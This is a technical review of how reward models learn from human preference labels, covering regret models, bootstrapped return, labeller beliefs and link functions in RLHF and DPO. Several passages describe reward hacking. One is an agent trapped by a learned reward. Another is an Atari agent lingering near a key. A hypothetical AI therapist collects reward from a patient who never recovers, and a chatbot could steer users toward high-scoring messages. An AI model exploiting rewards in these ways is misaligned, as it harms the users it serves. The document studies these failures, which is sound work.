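PAWS first fits an advantage function to the labels. It then imitates the recorded segments, weighting every action in a segment by e^(the segment's total advantage/λ). A smaller λ makes the imitation more selective. With λ = 1, segments with total advantages of 0, −1 and −3 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05.

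Taranovic and colleagues weight whole segments because a label constrains only a segment's total. Suppose a robot makes one perfect move and one bad one, with advantages of 0 and −2. A learned function that assigns −1 to each gives the same total and predicts the same choice, but an agent trained on single steps would learn to avoid the perfect move as much as the bad one. Labels on enough overlapping segments would separate the two moves, but with only a few hundred labels on 64-step segments, many such errors remain possible.

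When the researchers weighted single steps by their learned advantages instead, success fell from 78% to 67% with 500 labels and from 51% to 40% with 50. This qualifies the claim that a program learns A* from regret labels. With few labels, the function it learns can rank segments usefully but score individual actions unreliably, and an agent that uses the function as a reward needs those individual scores.

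However, the data suited whole-segment weights because each recording came from a policy of fixed skill, so good actions tended to occur together. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better if good and bad actions are mixed at random within segments, as they are when researchers create poor behaviour by adding noise to an expert's actions.

They also collected human labels for two of the tasks. Ten people each compared 50 pairs per task, and each training run used one person's labels. In the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded 86.0% of the time, imitation 73.6%, Preference IQL 64.0% and Contrastive Preference Learning 55.6%. With so few labels, the last two did worse than imitation, which ignores the labels. The differences on the button-pressing task were smaller, and PAWS's lead over Preference IQL there was within the margin of error.

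### Adding safety labels

Someone comparing two drives may prefer the faster one even if both cars came close to a crash. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore ask people which segment does the task better and whether each segment is safe. Their method, PreSa, minimises the loss from Contrastive Preference Learning subject to a safety constraint.

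PreSa computes how much more likely a segment's actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy that imitates the recorded data. It compares this score with the average over all segments, and the logistic curve turns the difference into a probability that the segment is safe. The correct safety labels must have a probability of at least δ on average, and training puts more weight on safety when they don't. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the measure of unsafe behaviour from 2.21 to 0.72 and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. A measure of up to 1 counts as safe.

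PreSa stayed within the safety limit on 14 of 17 representative tasks. A method that first learned separate reward and cost functions exceeded the limit on most of these tasks, though it usually earned more reward.

Gong and colleagues based the synthetic preference labels in these tests on cumulative reward rather than regret, because computing A* would have meant solving every task first. They argue that A* is a reshaped reward with the same optimal policy. But that result applies to an agent that trains on A* as a reward, and PreSa has no such stage. In the grid world, labels based on partial return split evenly between two-step segments that stop short of the goal. The policy that best fits those labels moves in each of the four directions 25% of the time. Using cumulative reward does less harm if the reward at each step already measures progress, which may be why the method still worked.

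In a smaller test with real human labels, on two simulated driving tasks, evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for Contrastive Preference Learning, which had received one overall preference per pair and no safety labels. Each method had about 30 drives per task, so the difference is roughly five drives out of about 60.

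## 2024 to 2025: comparisons that depend on what the labeller believes

The regret model assumes that labellers know what each action leads to. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy object that this is often untrue, since one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people make badly. If a labeller is wrong about how the world works, a regret-based learner can treat choices that result from the error as evidence of what the labeller wants.

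### A labeller who thinks the edges wrap around

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose the world is a row of seven cells, the treasure is in cell 7 and each move gives a reward of −1. The robot starts in cell 2. In segment A it moves one step left, to cell 1, and in segment B it moves two steps right, to cell 4.

Cell 1 is a dead end, but one labeller thinks that a robot leaving the row on the left reappears on the right. That labeller and a better-informed one count the moves differently:

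| Segment | Moves shown | Moves still needed (real world) | Moves still needed (if edges wrap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one step left | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B, two steps right | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The informed labeller compares totals of 7 moves for A and 5 for B, so under the logistic link they choose B 88% of the time. The mistaken labeller compares totals of 2 for A and 5 for B, and chooses A 95% of the time. Partial return counts only the moves shown, so it predicts that both labellers choose A 73% of the time.

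Suppose a regret-based learner receives the mistaken labeller's answers. The learner correctly models the wall as solid and is built on the assumption that the labeller knows this. According to the labels, pushing left from cell 1 has no regret and stepping right has a regret of 2. Pushing left actually keeps the robot in cell 1 forever, so the learner must infer that the labeller wants it there. A reward of 0 for pushing against the wall and −2 for stepping away would fit the labels, but an agent trained on that reward never reaches the treasure.

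The example works only if the labeller keeps believing that the edges wrap around. Anyone who watched the robot push against the wall and stay put would presumably drop that belief. Marklund and Van Roy treat beliefs as fixed, but mention that the model could be extended to a labeller who learns from the segments.

### Scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return

Their alternative score is the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of the future to the rewards in the segment:

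bootstrapped return = r(first step) + … + r(last step) + V(last state)

V can be any function of the state. It doesn't have to be accurate or assume that the agent will behave optimally. Knox and colleagues had tried a version that used the true optimal values. The change in expected return differs from that version only in that it subtracts the value of the first state.

The learner fits r and V together, using the logistic link and the usual cross-entropy loss. It then discards V and trains the agent on r. For the mistaken labeller, a reward of −1 per move fits the labels if V is −1 in cell 1 and −3 in cell 4. The labeller's error is then in V, not r, so an agent that accounts for the wall moves to the right.

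Some comparisons separate the two functions directly. Suppose one segment goes from cell 2 to cell 4 in two moves, and another goes from cell 3 to cell 4 in one. Both end in the same cell, so V cancels, and both labellers prefer the shorter segment 73% of the time. In chess, people may often choose the segment in which the opponent loses a queen, but the learner should attribute that preference to V, because the player's only goal is to win.

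### Two axioms and the alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify the score with two axioms about a person's preferences over lotteries, which here are probability distributions over endless futures.

1. Some reward function ranks the lotteries as the person does. The lottery with the higher average reward per step wins, and if the averages are equal, the one that accumulates more reward along the way wins.
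2. The person has some policy and some rules of the world in mind, right or wrong. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with the first segment, and continues as they imagine, to the lottery that begins with the second.

The second axiom also requires the imagined future to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever the segment ends. The alignment theorem then has two parts. Some pair (r, V) reproduces the person's preferences between segments through bootstrapped returns, and in every pair that does so, r ranks the endless futures as the person does. The argument goes as follows:

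1. The total reward of an endless future can be infinite, so subtract from every reward the long-run average that the person expects. The future after a segment then has a finite total, which depends only on the segment's last state. This total serves as V, which proves the first part.
2. Suppose another pair, r′ and V′, ranks all segments in the same way. Among segments that end in the same state, V and V′ cancel, so the sums of r and the sums of r′ must produce the same ranking.
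3. Rescale r and r′ so that the worst step scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose they disagree about some other step, which scores 0.6 under r and 0.4 under r′.
4. Compare a long segment that repeats this step with a long segment in which half the steps are the best and half are the worst. The mixture averages 0.5, so r favours the repetition and r′ favours the mixture. This contradicts step 2, so r and r′ can differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

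The constant does no harm here because all the futures are endless. The person's beliefs affect the reward only through the average they expected, which is part of this constant.

Step 4 relies on segments that no robot could produce, such as moving from cell 2 to cell 3 a hundred times in a row without going back. The theorem can use them because it assumes that people have preferences over any sequence of states and actions. If people make logistic errors, such long comparisons are unnecessary because the error rates reveal the sizes of the gaps, but the result then depends on the link again.

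### Two simulated labellers with the same goal

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two labellers who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both labellers expect the robot to get closer to the goal on 90% of its moves and to stay put on the rest. One knows the walls are solid. The other thinks the grid wraps around, so places a high value on all four corners.

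Each labeller compared pairs of short random walks, with logistic errors in the choices. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed pairs in which both walks ended in the same cell. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either labeller's choices. After about 15,000 labels, the typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 for the lowest learned reward to 1 for the highest.

That is a lot of labels for 25 cells, and more than eight times as many as the delivery study kept after filtering out unreliable participants. Learning was even slower when the researchers multiplied the first labeller's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in V then dominated the choices. Using only pairs that end in the same cell removed this problem and sped up learning. Both labellers followed the learner's own model exactly, so the simulation shows that the method can work if people judge by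 bootstrapped return, but doesn't test whether they do.

### Which learner recovers the goal

A learner usually has to guess how people judge, and the guess can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy worked through every combination of labeller and learner, assuming unlimited labels. When the labeller judges by regret, they also assume the learner knows how the world works. "Yes" means the learned reward leads to what the labeller wants.

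| How the labeller judges | Partial-return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

If people judge by partial return, the bootstrapped-return learner can fit their labels by setting V to zero, but the regret learner can fail. Suppose a world has a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state gives a reward of −0.1 per step, leaving it gives 0, and every step that starts in the bad state gives −1. A labeller who compares single steps by partial return prefers leaving. The regret learner infers that leaving is the better decision, and its agent then averages at most −0.5 per step, whereas staying would give −0.1. Knox and colleagues had already seen this weakness in their simulations.

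The partial-return learner fails in the opposite case. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and leads to a state that the labeller values at 1, while action b has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the labeller chooses a 82% of the time. If the dataset contains enough such pairs, the learner assigns a higher reward to action a than to action b. The reward it learns therefore depends on which pairs the researchers ask about, even if the labeller's values are correct.

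The third row limits the claim that bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs. A labeller who judges by regret and thinks that the edges wrap around makes the same choices as one whose real goal is to push against the wall, with V equal to zero, so the bootstrapped-return learner makes the same mistake as the other two. Avoiding that mistake depends on people not judging by regret, and the human evidence doesn't fully fit either model. In the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, people made only about half the allowance for the starting state that regret requires, while bootstrapped return requires none. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a separate term for the starting state, which would cover behaviour between the two models, but they did not test it.

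### Evidence that beliefs change people's labels

There is some direct evidence from people that labellers' beliefs about the agent affect their labels, but it doesn't cover beliefs about the world. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the labeller thinks the agent will follow. Its co-authors include Bradley Knox and Scott Niekum, who both worked on the original regret proposal.

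Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. A car that learns from this labeller but drives imperfectly may go over the cliff.

In the experiment, people watched 15 pairs of simulated drives. Both drives in each pair were legal, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

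People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other person. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car.

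Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labellers with different beliefs about an agent that sometimes moved at random in a grid with two cliffs. Accurate beliefs usually led to better results, but not always. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels from simulated labellers who believed this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when they believed the agent had perfect control. When a tenth of its moves were random, believing in perfect control led to a higher return than believing the true figure (3.1 against 1.5).

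They recommend showing labellers representative samples of the agent's current behaviour. This makes sense for their method, Contrastive Preference Learning, because it learns a policy directly from the labels, and the labeller's expectations become part of that policy. In theory, a bootstrapped-return learner doesn't need this correction, because the value function V would absorb a labeller's pessimism about the agent.

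People can also be wrong about what they have seen. For instance, a labeller may approve of a robot hand that appears to be grasping a ball but is only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating the feedback as a judgement of what the person believes happened. Bootstrapped return doesn't account for such mistakes because it assumes that the labeller sees every state correctly.

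### When a learner rewards the means

Even a labeller whose beliefs are all correct can mislead a learner that assumes partial return. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may just want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which will serve more vegetables, even if the person would prefer healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this confusion can lead to very poor results in a world with only three states.

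The agent earns 0 per step in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and M in the goal state. It can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state.

If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 in 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, the best possible average.

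In a task that never ends, the optimal value of a state measures how much more the agent will earn from there than it would at its long-run average rate. We set the value of the common state to 0. Starting in the intermediate state saves an average wait of 15 steps, during which the agent would earn nothing instead of the average 1.12 per step. The intermediate state's value is therefore 15 × 1.12, or 16.76 using the unrounded average. To reach the goal from there, the agent loses 1 in reward and uses a step worth 1.12, so the goal's value is 2.12 higher, or 18.88.

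Suppose a learner mistakes these values for rewards. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects 16.76 on every step. One that keeps returning to the goal collects 16.76 + 18.88 in 17 steps, or 2.10 per step. The trained agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world.

A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, the agent gets stuck once the value has a weight of about 13%. With a goal worth 1,000 and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a weight of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight above zero, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

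They identify two features that make a task vulnerable: states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states with a high value but a low reward that it can visit as often as it likes. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient's first step is to resist a compulsion for a minute. If the learned reward function gives a reward for this step, the therapist can collect it repeatedly from a patient who never recovers, whereas a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward.

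### Why rewarding the optimal advantage is safe

These results seem to conflict with the proof by Knox and colleagues that an agent trained on the optimal advantage, A*, still behaves optimally. In both cases the labellers think about the future and the learner assumes partial return. But the two learned functions differ, and in the three-state world they lead to opposite behaviour:

| Policy | True reward per step | Per step if V* is the reward | Per step if A* is the reward |
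|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Always stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 16.76 | −2.12 |
| Always move | 1.12 | 2.10 | 0 |

With V* as the reward, the agent receives reward on every step for being in a promising position. With A*, it receives the true reward plus a reward only for improving its position. An agent that stays put doesn't improve its position, and in any cycle the gains and losses in position cancel out. The last column is therefore the true reward minus 1.12 for every policy, so the ranking is correct.

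Which function the learner recovers depends partly on the form of the reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, that every pair compares single-step segments from the same state, and that a chain of such pairs links all the states. The labeller judges each segment by r(first state) + V*(next state). The first term is the same for both segments and cancels, so the choices depend only on the difference in V* between the two next states. The learner scores each segment by the reward of the state it enters, so it learns V* plus a constant.

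A labeller who judged by regret without the correction for luck would also subtract V*(first state), but this term cancels too, so the labels on these pairs would be identical. The harm on such pairs therefore comes from a reward function that can't represent A*, not from the choice between these scores. Entering the intermediate state from the common state is progress and staying there is a mistake, but a reward that depends only on the state assigns both the same value.

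The failure can also occur when estimates of V* are inaccurate. With logistic errors, a labeller would prefer staying in the common state to reaching the intermediate one about once in 19 million comparisons, so a learner could not estimate the gap of 16.76 between these states from any real dataset. But if the learner places the goal 2.12 above the intermediate state, any estimated gap above 0.14 would trap the agent.

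A more flexible reward, with a separate number for each step from one state to another, can represent A*, but the learner won't necessarily find it. Pairs that share a starting state don't show how steps from different states compare. The learner could therefore add any number to the rewards for all the steps that leave a given state and fit the labels equally well. One choice of these numbers gives A*, and another gives V* of the next state.

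Pairs with different starting states determine what the learner recovers, and the result depends on how much of the starting state's value people subtract. If they subtract all of it, as regret requires, the learner recovers A* up to a constant, and the constant is harmless in a task that never ends. If they subtract none of it, as under bootstrapped return, the learner recovers the reward plus the value of the next state. Under this learned reward, the agent gets 15.76 per step for staying in the intermediate state and 3.21 for always moving, so it stays.

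The shared starting state and the restriction to states alone therefore explain much of the difference between the two results, but how far the labeller allows for the start also matters. The weights from the delivery study suggest that people partly allow for it. Relative to the partial return, they gave the last state's value a weight of 0.94 and the first state's value −0.53. In the long run, the average value before a step equals the average value after it, so a learner that fits single steps judged this way in effect adds 0.41 of the value to the true reward. In the three-state world, that would give the agent 5.9 per step for staying in the intermediate state and 2.0 for always moving. This extrapolates a long way from 50 people and one delivery map, but it suggests that partly allowing for the start may not be enough.

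### Longer clips, fresh labels and shared endings

Longer segments weaken the effect because the final value is counted only once, while rewards add up over every step. In the three-state world, a labeller who judges by bootstrapped return prefers one step in the intermediate state to one step in the common state, since −1 + 16.76 is more than 0. The preference reverses when the segments last 17 steps or more, because the rewards in the intermediate state then total −17 or less, and adding 16.76 leaves the sum below 0.

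Something similar to the three-state trap has happened with rewards learned from people. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 experiment that climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high near the key. But *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the original report, found persistent failures of this kind only when the researchers stopped collecting new labels. People who keep watching the agent can mark down the clips in which it gets stuck.

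Researchers can also choose pairs that end in the same state. If people judge by bootstrapped return, the end state's value V cancels, and comparing single steps recovers the true reward of the state each step leaves. In the three-state world, these rewards are 0, −1 and 20 for the common, intermediate and goal states. But if people judge by regret without the correction for luck, a state-only learner trained on the same pairs learns the reward minus the value of the starting state. It assigns the three states rewards of 0, −17.76 and 1.12, and the agent never leaves the common state.

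## 2023 to 2026: which choice model language-model training assumes

People who label a chatbot's behaviour usually compare two whole replies to the same message. In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the state and each reply is a single action, so every segment is one step long. Labels like these fit partial return and regret equally well.

### One reply as one action

As with longer segments, the program fits the same function g to the labels under either model. g is the reward function if people judge by partial return and the optimal advantage function, A*, if they judge by regret.

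Engineers then train the chatbot to give a reply with a high g at each turn, without considering how the conversation will continue. If g is a reward function, this amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has explained this choice for systems such as ChatGPT, which hold conversations of many turns. The labels provide no basis for it, because the partial-return model, applied to single replies, leads to the same g whatever the discount factor is. If g is A*, the assumption is unnecessary, because A* already includes the effect of later turns and the best reply is the one with the highest g.

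Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday but doesn't mention a budget. Guessing a plan is worth 2 and ends the conversation. Asking about the budget is worth 0 in itself but leads to a plan worth 5. An annotator who judges by partial return prefers the guess 88% of the time. An annotator who judges by regret compares A*, which is 0 for the question and −3 for the guess, and so prefers the question 95% of the time. Standard training on the first annotator's labels therefore produces a chatbot that guesses, while training on the second's produces one that asks.

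The two models agree when the first reply ends the task, as in summarising a document, so the argument matters only for conversations. It doesn't depend on language models writing a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training often treats the choice of tokens as a sequence of actions with a single score at the end, but this is only a way to search for a good reply, and the score can be a reward or an advantage.

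### Longer conversations and the missing evidence

The partial-return and regret readings would lead to different programs if annotators compared stretches of several replies. Knox points out that with a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first reply in each stretch. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the replies.

They would also differ if engineers trained a chatbot to maximise its total score over a conversation. Because the labels only compare replies to the same message, the program could add any number to the scores of all the replies to that message and still fit the labels equally well. This does no harm when the chatbot chooses one reply at a time, but over a whole conversation it could learn to steer users towards messages whose replies happen to have high scores.

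Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to recover an actual reward function for such training. A reward function might still work when users' behavior changes, and it would let a chatbot learn from the long-term results of its replies. But keeping A* up to date during fitting remains a research problem for language models.

Knox and colleagues favor the regret model for language-model training mainly because it gives a consistent explanation of what engineers already do. Annotators may not judge by regret, however. Knox calls the idea that they do a hypothesis, and the human evidence for it comes from the delivery task. An annotator comparing two replies has no list of rewards and may never think about the next turn.

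Comparisons of replies to the same message could not fully settle the question. Both replies start from the same state, so regret makes the same predictions as a score that adds expected future reward without subtracting the value of that state. Pairs like the holiday question and the guess could show whether annotators consider the future at all, if researchers knew the value of each reply by itself.

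### When only the order of replies matters

The other half of the choice model is the link function. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model doesn't need the right link function if it is only used to pick the best reply. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 100.

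Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time and that their accuracy rises with the true difference in reward. Both the logistic and the probit link satisfy this. From this assumption, Sun and colleagues prove that any model agreeing with nearly all the labels must also order most pairs correctly. The assumption fails when a large difference is hard to see, as with the misplaced decimal point in a dose.

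Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a related result for the logistic link. If the errors on all options are independent and have the same distribution, a logistic fit to unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks the options correctly. The errors can be normal, so the ranking is correct even when the choices follow the probit link.

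Order is enough for best-of-N sampling, but most training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard solution. If c is the strength of the penalty, r the reward and π₀ the starting model, the best policy is

π(reply) = π₀(reply) × e^(r/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Suppose that three replies start out equally likely and c is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model gives the best reply 67% of the time. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, it does so 94% of the time, although the order is the same.

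Sun and colleagues only need scores that put replies in the right order, so they can replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one reply at a time and predicts whether the annotator chose it, and the log odds of that prediction serve as the score. In effect, it estimates how often a reply beats a random opponent. If replies A, B and C have true scores of 3, 2 and 0 and annotators make logistic errors, the replies' average win rates against each other are 84%, 57% and 8%. These give log odds of 1.67, 0.30 and −2.40, which are in the same order as the true scores.

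They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using replies from six language models to prompts from two public datasets. Existing reward models supplied the true scores, and simulated annotators made logistic errors at rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each learned reward model to pick the best of 500 replies. The classifiers generally picked better replies, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry model had the right link in every run, so its disadvantage must have come from handling limited, noisy data less well.

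Sun and colleagues also let the simulated annotators compare replies to different prompts. These replies differ more in quality, so the labels contained fewer errors, and reward models trained on them chose better replies. If real people labelled such pairs, their answers could also test the regret model. It predicts that people prefer the best possible reply to a question that can't be answered well over a mediocre reply to an easy question, because the best possible reply has no regret.

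### Two groups of labellers

Training data usually combine the labels of many people, and combined choices need not follow the logistic link even if every person's choices do. Suppose that half the labellers care only about accuracy and half only about tone. Reply A is accurate and friendly, B is inaccurate but friendly, and C is inaccurate and rude. Each fault lowers the score by 3 for the people who care about it:

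| Pair | Accuracy group | Tone group | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% |
| B over C | 50% | 95.3% | 72.6% |
| A over C | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

If people prefer A to B 72.6% of the time, and B to C at the same rate, the logistic link predicts that they prefer A to C 87.6% of the time and the probit link predicts 88.6%. Both are too low, since the rate is 95.3%. The straight-line link fits all three rates exactly, although nobody in either group follows it. A researcher who chose the link with the best fit would therefore learn how the groups are mixed rather than how anyone makes decisions.

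The combined labels can also favour a reply that is worse on average, because each comparison counts as one vote however much the user cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps students apply to university and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and value this information at 10, while the rest find it a slight nuisance, worth −1. The average value is 1.2. But with logistic errors, almost all of the poorer users and 27% of the richer ones choose the reply with the information, or 42% of all users. A logistic fit gives that reply a score 0.34 below the alternative, so the assistant learns to leave the information out.

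Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair is equally common, the logistic fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. People can manipulate this rule by misreporting their preferences, so annotators who want to influence a chatbot have a reason to misreport theirs. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, however many labels it has.

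### A distribution of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting this kind of disagreement with distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is normal, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on the reply. The predicted probability follows Thurstone's Case III, with unequal standard deviations and no correlation, except that a neural network estimates the means and standard deviations from the text. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the first reply is 92%. If the first reply divides opinion and has a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 63%. A second version instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model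 Alignment* (2025) also allows non-normal distributions.

The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They fitted the models without indicating which criterion applied to each comparison. They then gave the fitted models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A cautious rule scores each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so disagreement about a reply lowers its score.

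| Model and labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Logistic, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Logistic, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, both, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, both, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

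The distributions were useful because of the cautious rule, without which both versions favoured the harmful reply more often than the logistic model did. But the version using normal distributions showed that the data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Differences between replies explained 53% of the variation in scores when the labels were mixed, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

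*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 9. The probabilities that the language model gives to the nine digits as the next token after a reply become the distribution of that reply's score. Suppose one reply has a 20% chance of scoring 5 and an 80% chance of scoring 7, while another is equally likely to score 4 or 6. The first reply wins unless it scores 5 and the other scores 6, so the model predicts that people prefer it 90% of the time. The formula counts a tie as a loss for whichever reply the annotator chose, so the probabilities of the two options can add up to less than one, unlike with a symmetric link. Siththaranjan and colleagues split ties evenly.

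The February 2026 method did well on average over four benchmarks for reward models:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, DeepSeek, 27 billion parameters | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Ordinal, Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

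These models differ in size and training data, so the table is weak evidence about the choice model itself. The ordinal model also came last of the three on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human votes. In a fairer test, replacing only the ordinal loss with the Bradley–Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered the results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Part of the training data came from UltraFeedback, which was labeled by an AI, so even the ordinal loss's small advantage is not clear evidence about how people choose.

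Labels that marked replies as good, normal or bad raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, leaving the 32-billion-parameter model's average slightly lower, at 73.9. In a separate role-playing test, where annotators had marked quality more carefully, they raised a smaller model's score from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 66.3 for the Bradley–Terry model.

### Policies trained without a reward model

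Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It solves the earlier formula for the reward:

r = c × ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) + c × ln Z

Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when the program compares two of them. The program puts the remaining difference into the logistic link and adjusts π to fit the labels. When c is 1 and two replies start out equally likely, a 73% preference for the first should lead the trained model to make it 2.7 times as likely as the second. The link therefore determines the policy directly, with no separate stage for correcting it.

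DPO can go wrong when a pair has only one label, because its loss keeps falling however much more likely the chosen reply becomes relative to the rejected one. Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO, instead uses the loss (h − 1)², where h is c times the difference in log ratios between the chosen and the rejected reply. If a share p of people prefer the first reply, the average loss is smallest when h, calculated with that reply as the chosen one, equals 2p − 1. This is a form of the straight-line link, and the best value of h is at most 1 even if everyone agrees. Of the seven training methods that Raheja and Pochhi list by choice model, four assume Bradley–Terry and none assumes the probit link.

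Zhang and Ying's method for training a policy from choice rates shows most directly why the link matters. It changes the policy slightly at random and generates pairs of outcomes from the old and new versions. Several people choose between the outcomes in each pair. The method then applies the inverse of the link to each choice rate to recover the difference in reward. The average of these differences estimates how much better the new version is. The method moves the policy in the direction of the random change, or in the opposite direction if the average is negative.

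Suppose the new version is better by 3 in a quarter of the pairs and worse by 0.95 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.04. With logistic errors, people prefer the new version 95.3% of the time in the first kind of pair and 27.9% of the time in the second. Applying the inverse logistic link to these rates recovers 3 and −0.95. The inverse probit link gives 1.67 and −0.59, which average −0.02, so the program moves the policy the wrong way. Counting wins would also fail, because people prefer the new version in only 45% of comparisons. Zhang and Ying's 2025 method for unknown links has people compare whole batches of outcomes, in which a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

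The earlier method, which inverts the link, also needs several answers per pair. With only one, the choice rate is 0% or 100%, where the inverse of either link is infinite. Zhang and Ying keep the rates just inside these extremes, but a single answer still gives almost no information about the size of a reward difference.

### Learning the link, and the few tests on real labels

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) estimates the policy without assuming a particular link. It assumes only that a better reply is at least as likely to win. This is possible because the reward difference between replies A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Given a rich enough set of replies, the only way to rescale all the differences without breaking this rule is to multiply them by a constant. Limiting how far the policy may drift from the starting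 model then fixes the constant.

One of Kallus's methods alternates between finding the increasing curve that best fits the labels and adjusting the policy to that curve. Another uses a smoother curve. A third compares pairs of labels with one another and still uses a logistic loss because it is easy to optimise.

To test them, Kallus mixed two logistic curves in equal parts, one shifted left and the other right by the same amount. The mixture could describe a group of labellers in which half lean towards the reply on the left of the screen and half towards the one on the right. With the largest shift tested, people choose the better reply 56% of the time when the true difference is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. A logistic model fitted to these rates would make the second difference about 11.5 times the first.

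In simulations with 1,000 labels each, DPO matched the new methods when there was no shift and did steadily worse as the shift grew. The smooth-curve method did best throughout. Kallus found the same pattern when training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated labels for 5,000 prompts, though the smooth-curve method was less stable there. Kallus ran this experiment only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively. All the methods assume that one link holds for every pair, so they can't correct for labellers who notice some kinds of difference and miss others.

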